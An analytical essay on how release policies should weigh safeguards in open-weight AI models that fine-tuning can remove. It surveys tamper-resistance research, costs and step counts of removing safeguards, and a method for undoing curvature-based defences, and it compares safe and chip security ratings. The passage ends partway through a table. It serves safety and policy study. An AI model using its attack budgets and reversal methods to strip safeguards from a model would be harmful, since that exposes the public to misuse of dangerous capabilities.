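# How release policies should credit safeguards that only delay removal

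## Why safeguards in released weights delay removal and do not prevent it

A large AI model, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model costs far less, so anyone with a copy of the weights and computers large enough to hold them can run it.

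Some developers keep a model's weights on their own machines and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. These downloadable models are often called "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate because the developers usually hold back the training data or part of the code (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with guidance from over 100 experts, says that open weights let outside researchers study a model closely, let small organisations adapt it to minority languages or legal drafting, and let users keep sensitive data on their own devices.

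Open weights also let people with bad intentions change the model. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with, say, biological weapons or cyberattacks, but people who have the weights can train them to stop refusing. A safety team or regulator reviewing a release for approval therefore has to decide how much a safeguard should count if it can slow down people who want to remove it but can't stop them.

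### What a developer gives up on release

Every request to a hosted model passes through computers that the developer controls, so the developer can log the request, block it, close the account behind it, or replace the model for every user at once. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights and over three million downloads a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the copies people had already downloaded.

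Taking a model down from hosting sites makes its weights harder to find, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But anyone who has a copy can keep running it or upload it elsewhere. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, lists what a developer permanently loses by releasing weights: the means to detect and disrupt misuse, to improve safeguards as weaknesses come to light, to control who has access, and to withdraw the model.

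This makes release irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote together, puts this point at the centre of its guidance. Holding back a model that turns out to be harmless delays its benefits by some months, but the developer can still open it at any time. Releasing a model that turns out to be dangerous is a much more serious mistake because nobody can undo it.

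Most changes that people make to downloaded models are innocent. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, on a much smaller scale than the original training. Some companies offer fine-tuning as a hosted service, where they keep the weights, monitor how customers use them and can revoke access. When people fine-tune downloaded weights, no provider is monitoring them or able to revoke their access. Researchers use the word "tampering" for any change to a model's weights or internal workings after release, including fine-tuning, even if the change isn't malicious. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on commonly used datasets can weaken a model's safety training without the user intending it.

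### Filters outside the weights, safeguards inside them

Hosted services rely heavily on filters. A separate program, often a smaller AI model, checks each prompt before it reaches the main model, or each answer before it reaches the user, and blocks what looks dangerous. Users can try to evade the filter, but they can't alter or remove it.

A developer can publish a filter together with the weights, but the filter is a separate program, and a user who doesn't want it can simply not run it. That takes no training and hardly any skill. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) says that published filters can still prevent accidental harm, protect against unsophisticated users and give other companies a starting point for safe products. But they offer no protection against anyone who actively wants to remove them, so the safeguards that matter for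 a release decision are those trained into the weights themselves, of which there are three main kinds.

Refusal training, which comes late in a model's development, teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves its knowledge largely unchanged. It is the easiest of the three kinds of safeguard to undo. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the hacking abilities of two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

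Machine unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself after training. One such method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal activity on hazardous text no longer resembles the original, while its activity on harmless text stays the same. The model then answers dangerous questions badly even when it tries to answer them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes this as effective at making models safer, though it sacrifices some legitimate uses of the same knowledge, and adds that making it robust has been a persistent problem. This is probably because much of the knowledge remains in the model. Jain and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. If so, an attacker needs only enough new training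 to undo the wrapper, which is much less than it would take to teach the subject.

Developers filter training data before the model has learned anything. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter. A keyword list flagged documents that might deal with dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications), and a small classifier then selected which of those to drop. The filtering took less than one per cent of the computing used to train the model. An attacker who obtains a model trained this way has to teach it the missing material, because there is no suppressed knowledge to restore. Bengio and colleagues therefore rank data filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

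Data filtering also has limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information provided to them, for instance through a search tool. Filtering also seems to work much better for knowledge than for attitudes, such as a model's willingness to produce abusive text, which doesn't depend on any particular set of facts. The method of filtering matters too. Casper and colleagues point to a test in which OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss.

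### Why enough fine-tuning undoes any of them

Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so a practical defence can at most make harmful fine-tuning onerous.

They assert this without proving it, but the reasoning is fairly simple. Training set the weights, so more training can change them. At most, a safeguard could make removal take as many resources as training a comparable model from scratch, which is a very high limit. Tse and colleagues describe work on tamper-resistant training as an attempt to get closer to that limit. No safeguard has come close so far. Outside testers have typically needed at most a few hundred training steps to defeat safeguards that developers add after training, and even data filtering has shown resistance only up to about 10,000 steps.

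Encryption could in principle be an exception. A developer might publish weights that run only on approved hardware or with a key the developer keeps. But then people can't run the full model independently, which was the point of releasing the weights, and no one has yet shown such a scheme working for the largest models.

If safeguards in released weights only delay removal, a person deciding on a release has to ask how much work a safeguard makes for different people trying to remove it, and how much that work should count in the decision. Asking whether the safeguard "works" is not very useful, because it leaves out both questions.

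### Giving a safeguard credit

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model it has trained. Its testers disable the safeguards, conclude that the model could give an amateur substantial help towards a biological weapon, and rate the danger "high". Company policy forbids releasing anything above "moderate". The testers then try the model as it would ship, and it refuses nearly every dangerous request. Someone must now decide whether to keep the rating at high, lower it to moderate, or lower it further. The size of the reduction is the credit they give the safeguards, and the danger they think remains is the residual risk.

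One answer is to give safeguards that only delay removal no credit. The AI company Thinking Machines came close to this when it released its Inkling models in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that users can remove safety training, so a developer can't treat refusals as a durable safeguard. The company therefore fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and ran the dangerous-capability tests on those. These versions were no more dangerous than open-weight models already in circulation, and the company went ahead with the release.

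That procedure is simple, and nobody has to guess how long a safeguard will last. But according to the company, Inkling was not among the most capable models, and it would have passed even if its refusals had received no credit. The hypothetical "high" model is the hard case, because it can never be released if its safeguard gets no credit, whether removing that safeguard costs ten dollars or ten million.

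Hosted safeguards also fail. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition that produced over 60,000 successful attacks on the guardrails of 19 commercial AI systems, but they still value those guardrails because developers have greatly increased the effort that an attack requires. If that effort earns hosted safeguards some credit, it is hard to see why it should earn safeguards in released weights none. A host can notice an attack and respond, which is a reason to give safeguards in released weights less credit, but not obviously a reason to give them none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards.

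Unskilled users don't need to remove safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues describe how a capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, carries thousands of such versions, hundreds of them made from gpt-oss. Users' lack of skill therefore protects the public only until the first skilled person shares their work. That protection probably lasts longer when removal takes hazardous data as well as know-how, since fewer people will bother to collect the data and even fewer will post the result.

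Few people openly defend giving these safeguards full credit, but developers do so by default. A company that tests only the model it ships, and publishes the weights because that model behaved well, has assumed that the safeguards will stay on. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it under hostile fine-tuning before release. The assumption looks poor, because the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed protections against misuse. A safeguard that is so easy to remove can't justify lowering a model's risk rating from "high" to "low".

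Data filtering complicates both answers because it makes the model less capable, so a filtered model may earn a lower rating even in the test without safeguards. How much lower depends on how hard the testers try, since a model that still lacks the filtered knowledge after brief fine-tuning may gain it after longer fine-tuning on good data. A team that believes it is giving filtering no credit can therefore give it a lot by setting a small testing budget.

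### The units of delay

Researchers usually report durability as a number of training steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights change slightly. Batches vary in size, so a thousand steps in one laboratory can involve many times more text than a thousand in another. Other researchers count examples, tokens (the words and word fragments that models read) or computing time. Casper and colleagues list this variety of measures among the reasons results are hard to compare.

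Even an attack that takes thousands of steps can be cheap. The heaviest attack by O'Brien and colleagues on their filtered models used about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and took around 17 hours on two high-end chips. At an assumed rental price of three dollars per chip per hour, that is about $100. Their models were small, with 6.9 billion weights each, and the same number of steps on one of the largest open models would cost far more. Casper and colleagues estimate that in other settings, thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

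The bigger expense may be the data. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research dataset of fairly harmless stand-in material, part of a set of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. They think an attacker who had to assemble good training data could spend tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. But they concede that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the damage it can do. If the first attacker shares the data, later attackers also avoid the expense of assembling it.

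The skill needed to remove a safeguard may barely rise with the number of fine-tuning steps required. O'Brien and colleagues observe that somebody who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, code and expertise to run many more. A safeguard that lasts 10,000 steps instead of 100 may therefore exclude almost nobody new, because most people who lack the skill drop out before the first step.

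Calendar time matters most to defenders, but laboratory tests measure it least. The 17 hours of computing are a poor guide to how many days will pass between a model's release and the first copy online without safeguards. That depends on how long it takes to gather data and how many people are trying, so a popular model may lose its safeguards sooner than an obscure one with identical protection. AISI found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders can use those months to fix their systems before the same abilities become available to everyone. Another 17 hours would make no difference to them, but a safeguard that held for six months would roughly double the time they have.

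## How long current safeguards hold

For a while in 2024, lasting safeguards seemed possible. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, described a training method called TAR. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. They tested the finished safeguard against more than two dozen attacks, many of which were not used in training. In one version of the paper, they claimed that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. In the September 2024 version, they claimed thousands, with attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

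Other researchers re-tested TAR and a similar method, RepNoise, and overturned the original conclusions by changing ordinary details of the attack. By March 2026, Casper and colleagues saw this as the general pattern. Developers often report that a safeguard survives thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but in outside tests the best methods last around several hundred steps, and many methods fail within dozens. When a method lasts longer, the model has usually lost much of its general knowledge and fluency.

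Some of this gap may come from the use of different units, since 5,000 examples in batches of ten amount to only 500 steps. But TAR's developers counted steps, so units can't explain all of it. Developers also tend to test against the kinds of attack they designed the safeguard to resist, and attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those.

The figure of "several hundred steps" is a judgement based on many studies, which used different models, attacks and pass marks. Two larger tests in 2026 were more systematic.

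### One test for 21 models

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test for safeguards, because developers had each used their own attacks and scores, which made their methods hard to compare. They tried nine kinds of tampering, from ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data to deliberate attacks, on each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Five of these were versions of the same Llama model to which other researchers had added defences. For each pairing of model and attack, a program made 40 attempts with different settings and kept the most damaging result.

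Scores ran from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. All 21 models could be pushed above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. They still averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across all the malicious attacks, so an attacker wouldn't need to choose the kind of attack very carefully.

An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on a general-knowledge exam. Without that condition, the search found attacks that badly damaged the model. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59 per cent on the exam to 18 per cent while its harmfulness score rose. A model this damaged will comply with any request, but it probably can't give much useful help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The harmfulness score doesn't detect this, because an answer can be specific and convincing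 but still wrong.

Measuring general ability also shows when a defence works by making the model worse. The TAR version of Llama had a better worst-case score than the undefended version (0.12 lower), but before any attack it scored about 0.18 on the exam, against 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the loss came from ignoring the requested answer format, but most came from wrong answers. A developer who shipped this version would lose more than half of the model's exam score, and attackers could still turn the model to harmful use.

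Another defence, called CRL, gave some protection against accidental weakening of safeguards. After harmless fine-tuning, the model's average harmfulness score was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. Under malicious attacks, the average was 0.85 in both cases. CRL might therefore help a company that customises the model for its own business, but it would hardly hinder a deliberate attacker.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences and applied each to three models. Four barely changed the average malicious score on the two models that already had safety training. Two others cut the Llama models' exam scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and attackers could still make those models highly harmful.

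Defences did better when the researchers weakened the attack by making it shorter and using mostly harmless training data. After they tuned a defence called Booster against this weaker attack, it cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On one of the Llama models, it only cut the score from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, the tuned defences left every model at 0.82 or higher. So a developer who tested Booster on Qwen3-8B with the weaker attack could truthfully report that it stops nearly all harmful answers, even though an outside tester using the full-strength attack could find that it stops almost none.

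Bigger models don't seem to be safer. In preliminary tests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, while the 8-billion-weight version reached 0.83 under the same attack. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model also did slightly worse than the smaller version. These tests covered only one or two kinds of attack, and the leading open-weight models are even larger.

TamperBench reports the worst outcome an attacker can reach, but not the number of steps needed to reach it, which someone valuing a delay would want to know.

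### What happens when the attacker keeps training

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) followed attacks over time. Their starting point is that the developer has to settle on a defence before release, whereas the attacker can examine the released model before deciding how long to train.

The researchers reviewed fifteen defences and found two strategies. Some defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but try to make its general ability collapse as it does, leaving the attacker with a useless model. In both cases, the developer prepares the model for a limited version of the attack, such as a short rehearsal (as in TAR) or a small change to the weights. Once the model is public, an attacker can exceed those limits, so the researchers expected the protection to fade as training went on.

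To check, the researchers applied six of the defences to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights each and attacked each defended model at three levels of intensity, for a total of 72 runs. Each run lasted about 3,400 steps, and they measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during it. They ran the same attacks on undefended copies for comparison.

All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release. Their scores rose by 0.372 on average on a 0-to-1 scale, with individual rises between 0.022 and 0.520. TamperBench uses the same kind of scale, but its scores aren't directly comparable because the questions and attacks differed. A rise of 0.372 is large for this test, where even an undefended Llama-3.1 reached only 0.528 under the most intense attack. The six defended versions of that model finished between 0.515 and 0.527, so by the end the defences made practically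 no difference.

The timing is also discouraging. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the training data, roughly the first 1,100 steps, as it did in the undefended models. The defenses therefore seem to have added little delay, even before considering how much compute a thousand steps takes.

But the average hides some very different outcomes. Four of the runs under the most intense attack show the range:

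| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability, release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

The Vaccine run is the worst case for a developer, since the attack made the model both more harmful and more capable. VAA on Zephyr is the one clear success, because it kept harmfulness low at every intensity and checkpoint. But the developer would lose about a third of the model's general ability before release, compared with the undefended Zephyr's score of 0.664. On Qwen3, VAA didn't keep harmfulness down as well, but it was a partial success because the attacker ended up with a badly damaged model.

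The Zephyr result is too limited to support much. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once, with one dataset, and they note that their attack was finite, so a defence that holds for 3,400 steps could still fail at 10,000. They did not test nine of the fifteen defences. The 72 runs are better evidence that the tested defences usually fade than that any particular one lasts.

If defences fail because developers train against attacks that are too short, one remedy is to train against longer ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a way to do this, called PATCHER, which saves computing by reusing each simulated attack several times. In the main tests, on a model with 1.5 billion weights, the results depended heavily on the attack. PATCHER cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded after an attack from 56 to 18 per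 cent in one comparison, but only from 76 to 71 per cent in another.

In its developers' own tests, PATCHER beat every rival in all nine comparisons, but even in its best result about 16 per cent of harmful requests succeeded. An attacker with a copy of the model can also rephrase a request and try again. In the same tests, TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in all nine comparisons, which is very different from what TAR's developers reported in 2024.

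Resistance to fine-tuning also doesn't show that a safeguard resists attacks that take fewer resources. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning stayed brittle under tampering that needs no training.

### Data filtering and the 10,000 steps

All the defences so far start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge or behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered out documents about dual-use biology before training. They trained several models from scratch with the same design and amount of text, so that they could trace any difference in behaviour to the missing documents. The strictest filter used only the keyword list and removed every document that matched, about 8 per cent of the main training text. Filtering didn't lower the models' scores on general tests.

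O'Brien and colleagues report that these models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. They also fine-tuned the models on harmless encyclopedia text, to imitate a customer adapting the model for ordinary work. This did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the hazardous material, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Filtering therefore looks much better than the alternatives at withstanding accidental removal.

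The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers to measure how well filtered models use hazardous information supplied to them. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, because it disrupts the model's use of hazardous text whatever its source. But when the attack combined fine-tuning with supplied text, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

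How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model's extra help may be limited, because a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at finding answers online. The same may be true of models, so a filtered model might be a poor research assistant even with a search tool. When they wrote, they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

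*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites the 10,000-step figure for filtering and calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far. It also applies filtering to specialised biology models, which developers usually release with open weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at tasks involving viruses, and larger models tended to lose more.

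But another test of the same filtered language model gave a much lower number. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted the steps various protected models took to pass 60 per cent on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. In the fastest case, the strictly filtered model passed 60 per cent after about 126 steps. With a different attack setting, it had reached only 48 per cent when the run ended at 510 steps.

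Ten thousand is about eighty times 126, and several differences between the tests could contribute to the gap:

- O'Brien and colleagues used essentially one attack setting for all their runs. Rosati and colleagues tried different settings, and the choice made at least a fourfold difference to the filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues had themselves warned that other attacks would probably do better than theirs.
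- Rosati and colleagues stopped counting once the model reached a fixed pass mark. O'Brien and colleagues followed its scores through a long course of training. A model can pass 60 per cent on a quiz long before it has learned everything in the missing documents.
- WMDP-Bio is partly guessable. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a format in which the model doesn't see the choices together. Rosati and colleagues report ordinary WMDP-Bio scores. Some of the rise they saw, from 41 to 62 per cent, could be better exam technique.

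It's hard to say how much each of these explains, but it would be wrong to treat 126 as either a fluke or the true figure.

Both figures are for one model under particular attacks, and the lower one is more relevant to an attacker willing to try a few settings.

The filtered model still lasted longest in Rosati and colleagues' comparison. Under the fastest attack on each model, it lasted 126 steps, TAR lasted 66, and eight other methods lasted between 20 and 50. An unprotected Llama model lasted 10. But the filtered model comes from a different family from the others, and even the unfiltered version learns very little at some settings that work on Llama, so part of the filtered model's lead may not come from the filter.

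*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) takes this doubt further. Many different sets of weights can produce the same model behaviour, and some are much slower to fine-tune than others. The study changed the form of the weights in O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model and, with little effort, reproduced the apparent resistance of their filtered one. The unfiltered model had learned from all the biology documents, so its slow fine-tuning couldn't be due to missing knowledge. The study concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering once this effect is taken into account.

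Filtering is still useful, because the filtered models contain less knowledge of the filtered material at release and harmless fine-tuning doesn't change that. But it is now in doubt whether this lack of knowledge is why they are hard to train on that material. A developer who wants credit for 10,000 steps of resistance would need to show that the resistance survives a search over attack settings and that an unfiltered model of the same form doesn't share it.

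A newer approach tries to make the missing knowledge harder to learn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model away from the subject at intervals during its original training. For their model of 1 billion weights to match an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a related method, training their models on false biology, and found no convincing benefit over filtering. The DETER result is promising, but it comes from a small model and its developers' own attacks. It also raises the same question about whether the model lacks knowledge or is merely slow to train.

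### A limit on slowing training down

Rosati and colleagues also asked how far slowness can go as a defence, and here they have a mathematical result.

How far each step of fine-tuning can safely move the weights depends on curvature, meaning how quickly the slope of the error changes as the weights move. Where the curvature is high, a large change overshoots and makes the model worse, so the attacker has to take smaller steps and needs more of them. For the simplest training method, the paper gives the number of steps *k* as

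*k* ≥ (*L* × *d*)² / *ε*²

where *L* measures the greatest curvature, *d* is the distance from the starting weights to a solution, and *ε* is how close to the solution the attacker wants to get. Doubling the curvature therefore quadruples the bound. For the best possible method of this general type, the number of steps grows only with the square root of *L*, but it still grows.

A developer could in theory raise the distance *d* instead, or try to trap the attacker in a poor solution. Rosati and colleagues argue that neither works well, which leaves curvature as the remaining option. Useful fine-tuned models lie close to the original weights, so a developer can add little distance, and poor solutions that training can't escape are rare and extremely hard to find.

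The researchers' own method, SpecDef, changes the weights so that the curvature becomes enormous while the model's answers stay almost the same. At high enough strength, it made fine-tuning fail at every setting they tried. The model usually broke down within about ten steps, which they counted as a success because the attacker got nothing useful. Scores on general tests changed by at most about one percentage point. The method also worked on a model with 20 billion weights, and more advanced training methods didn't get around it.

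That is strong protection for ordinary use, because a company trying to adapt the model couldn't strip its safeguards by accident. But SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so the company couldn't adapt the model at all, and the freedom to adapt a model is one of the main reasons to publish its weights. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions might block only certain kinds of training.

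The protection is much weaker against an attacker who understands the defence. The proof first shows that, under certain assumptions, a developer who wants to raise curvature without limit while preserving the model's answers has to do it through the weight matrices, the large tables of numbers that make up most of the model. It then shows that an attacker can undo any such change by accepting a larger model. If the developer has raised the largest relevant value in those tables to *M*, an attacker who accepts a model about *k* times as large can reduce it to the *k*-th root of *M*.

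This tradeoff favors the attacker. If *M* is a million, a model twice as large reduces it to a thousand, and one three times as large reduces it to a hundred. If the developer squares *M* to a trillion, the attacker only has to double *k*, the factor by which the model is larger, to reach the same reduced number as before.

The researchers tried this on a small model with 360 million weights. At defence strengths of 100,000, one million and ten million, undoing the protection required a model about four, six and ten times as large. In the last case, the average training step took 7.5 seconds, up from 2.7, and memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes. Anyone with a decent graphics card could handle that. A tenfold increase in one of the largest open-weight models would be a serious obstacle for most individuals, though not for a state. Rosati and colleagues similarly say that such methods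 can deter attackers with little skill or computing power but offer little protection against well-resourced ones.

The proof assumes that the model's inputs stay within fixed bounds and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices don't greatly amplify signals or add unlimited curvature. The researchers argue that common designs meet these conditions closely enough, though the transformers behind today's language models require some further technical assumptions. The proof also assumes that the attacker knows enough about the defence to reverse it.

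The theorem covers only safeguards that work by slowing training, so it doesn't prove that every safeguard in released weights is easy to remove. It gives an amount of effort sufficient for an attacker to succeed, though less may be enough. It also excludes attackers who train their own model from scratch or copy the released model's abilities into another one.

The October 2026 re-test suggests that the filtered model resists mainly because its weights happen to be slow to train. If so, an attacker who restores the speed of training may be able to remove much of that resistance without collecting more data. If the model instead resists because it never saw the relevant documents, the attacker still has to find or write them, because faster training does not supply missing knowledge.

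## How safes, locks and chips are rated for resistance

A burglar with enough time and the right tools can get into any safe. Organisations that test safes therefore certify how long a design resists a stated attack, and evaluators of security chips do something similar. Both have to decide in advance which attacks testers may use and what counts as success. The filtered biology model received scores of both 126 and 10,000 steps partly because its tests differed on these details.

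### Minutes of work on a safe

UL, an American testing organisation formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, rates burglary-resistant safes under its standard UL 687. In the class names, TL means resistance to tools, TR means resistance to torches, and the number gives the minutes of attack. UL (2009) lists ten classes, which differ in the tools used, the length of the attack and the parts of the safe attacked. Testers attack only the door and front face of TL-15 and TL-30 safes, but they also attack the body of safes in classes ending in X6, such as TRTL-30X6. The insurer Jewelers Mutual describes TRTL-30X6 as 30 minutes of resistance to tools and torches on all six sides.

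American Security, a safe manufacturer, describes the TL-15 test in *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. Two skilled testers study the safe and its engineering drawings, then attack the door with chisels, hammers of up to 8 pounds, pry bars of up to 5 feet, half-inch drills, grinding points and devices that apply pressure. TL-30 testers have twice as long and can also use abrasive cutting wheels and power saws.

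A safe fails the test if testers open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through it. In the X6 classes, a hole in the body also counts, according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store. The standard is strict because a safe can fail before a thief could reach in and take much. A round hole of that size is about 2¾ inches across, too small for most people's hands.

The test is timed in net working time, which counts only the minutes when tools are attacking the safe and excludes those that testers spend changing a drill bit, resting or deciding what to try next. An attack with fifteen minutes of net working time can therefore take much longer overall, and a burglar who has never seen the drawings would probably need longer still. Even so, Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* describes TL-15 safes as offering "a limited degree of protection".

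### What a rating allows

A rating becomes useful when someone has to decide what to put in the safe. The DoD Lock Program's *Handy Matrix for Material Storage Requirements for Classified Information and AA&E* gives the rules for US military offices that hold cash (AA&E stands for arms, ammunition and explosives):

| Amount held | Acceptable storage |
|---|---|
| Under $7,500 | A fire-resistant vault, a burglary-resistant safe if there is no vault, or a Class 5 government-approved container |
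| $7,500 to $50,000 | A TL-15 safe or a Class 5 container |
| Over $50,000 | A TL-30 safe or a fire-resistant vault |

The matrix cites a chapter of the department's financial regulation as the source of these figures. The Department of Defense lists the July 2024 edition of that chapter as current.

The rule is crude, since an office with $60,000 faces the same minimum as one with $6 million, and nobody has to estimate how likely a burglary is. But it does require more resistance when a thief could gain more, and it gives a weak barrier limited credit. A TL-15 safe, for example, is enough for $40,000 but not for $60,000. A release policy could similarly let a safeguard of modest durability support the release of a moderately dangerous model but not a very dangerous one.

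Setting the thresholds would be much harder for models. An office can count the cash in its safe and can't lose more than that. A misused model usually harms people other than those who released it, and nobody can set a firm upper limit on the harm.

Insurers also use these ratings, but less mechanically. American jewellers often need at least a TL-15 or TL-30 safe to get insurance, according to American Security. The retailer Dean Safe says that how much an insurer will cover also depends on the contents, the location and other protections such as alarms.

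Short labels are easy to misread, even for people who work with them. The DoD Lock Program explains "TR" as torch resistance on all six sides, but UL has a TRTL-30 class in which testers attack only the door and front face. Someone who relied on that explanation could buy a torch-rated safe whose back nobody had tested.

### Counting noise as well as time

UL's minutes treat a quiet hand drill and a roaring power drill alike, although the second is far more likely to bring someone running. The European standard for safes, EN 1143-1, takes account of this difference. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition, which gives each tool two numbers. The tool coefficient is a charge per minute for noise, smoke and anything else that makes detection more likely. The basic value is a single charge for the trouble of obtaining the tool, carrying it to the site and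 knowing how to use it. The score for an attack is

*V* = (*t* × *c*) + *B*

where *t* is the total time in minutes during which tools were at work, *c* is the highest coefficient among the tools used, and *B* is the sum of their basic values. The result is in resistance units. One unit is the resistance that a safe offers to one minute's work with a tool whose coefficient is 1 and whose basic value is 0.

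Suppose the testers use a powerful hammer drill with a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 25. If they get through in five and a half minutes, the score is (5.5 × 10) + 25 = 80 units, leaving aside a few units for drill bits. That is the minimum for "complete access" at grade II, which means a hole about 35 centimetres across or an open door. If they got through in four minutes, the score would be 65 and the safe could earn only grade I. With small hand tools, which are quieter and have a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 0, the testers would need 16 minutes to reach 80 units, so the time a grade represents depends on the tools used.

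Each grade above 0 also has a lower requirement for "partial access", a hole about 12.5 centimetres across. For grade II it is 50 units. The grades for safes run from 0, which requires 30 units for both partial and full access, to X, which requires 900 for partial access and 1,350 for full access.

The grade depends on the lowest scores the testers can achieve. They choose the tools and plan of attack they think will produce the lowest result, and they may practise first. They must separately test any part of the safe they expect to be weaker. A loud tool helps them only if it saves enough time to offset its higher coefficient.

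The basic grade does not cover every attack. Testers are not allowed to pick or manipulate the lock, so the safe must carry locks rated separately under EN 1300, such as one class A lock for grade II or two class B locks for grade IV. Makers can also request extra tests for resistance to explosives or heavy core drills. Passing these adds letters to the grade, so anyone reading the label can see whether the safe passed. When an AI safeguard is described as "tamper-resistant", readers usually cannot tell which attacks it was tested against.

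Standards Malaysia repeats the European standard's warning that real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than tests, depending on the criminal, the site and the available tools. A safe's test score also varies with the skill of the testing team. The score is better for comparing safes than for predicting how long a burglary will take.

Ratings in training steps have the same limitation, but they tend to overstate resistance. A safe usually does better against burglars than in the laboratory, because its testers were skilled, well informed and looking for its weakest point. AI safeguards, by contrast, have mostly done worse against outsiders than in their developers' tests.

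The Malaysian edition also prints British insurance ratings for each grade, evidently in thousands of euros. These rise about 24-fold, from 9 at grade 0 to 219 at grade 6, while the units required for complete access rise about 13-fold. The insurers therefore allow more money per unit in stronger safes.

### Scoring an attack on a chip

The Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying security products, including the chips in bank cards. Its evaluators look for ways to break a product and judge how demanding each attack is, which they call its attack potential. The methodology in Common Criteria (2022) has five factors. The right-hand column applies them to a model with published weights:

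| Factor | Range of levels | A model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find, develop and carry out the attack | Under a day to over six months | Varies with the safeguard |
| Expertise | Layman to experts in several fields | Probably "proficient" for ordinary fine-tuning |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information to closely guarded secrets | Mostly public |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access to too little access for the attack to work | Unlimited |
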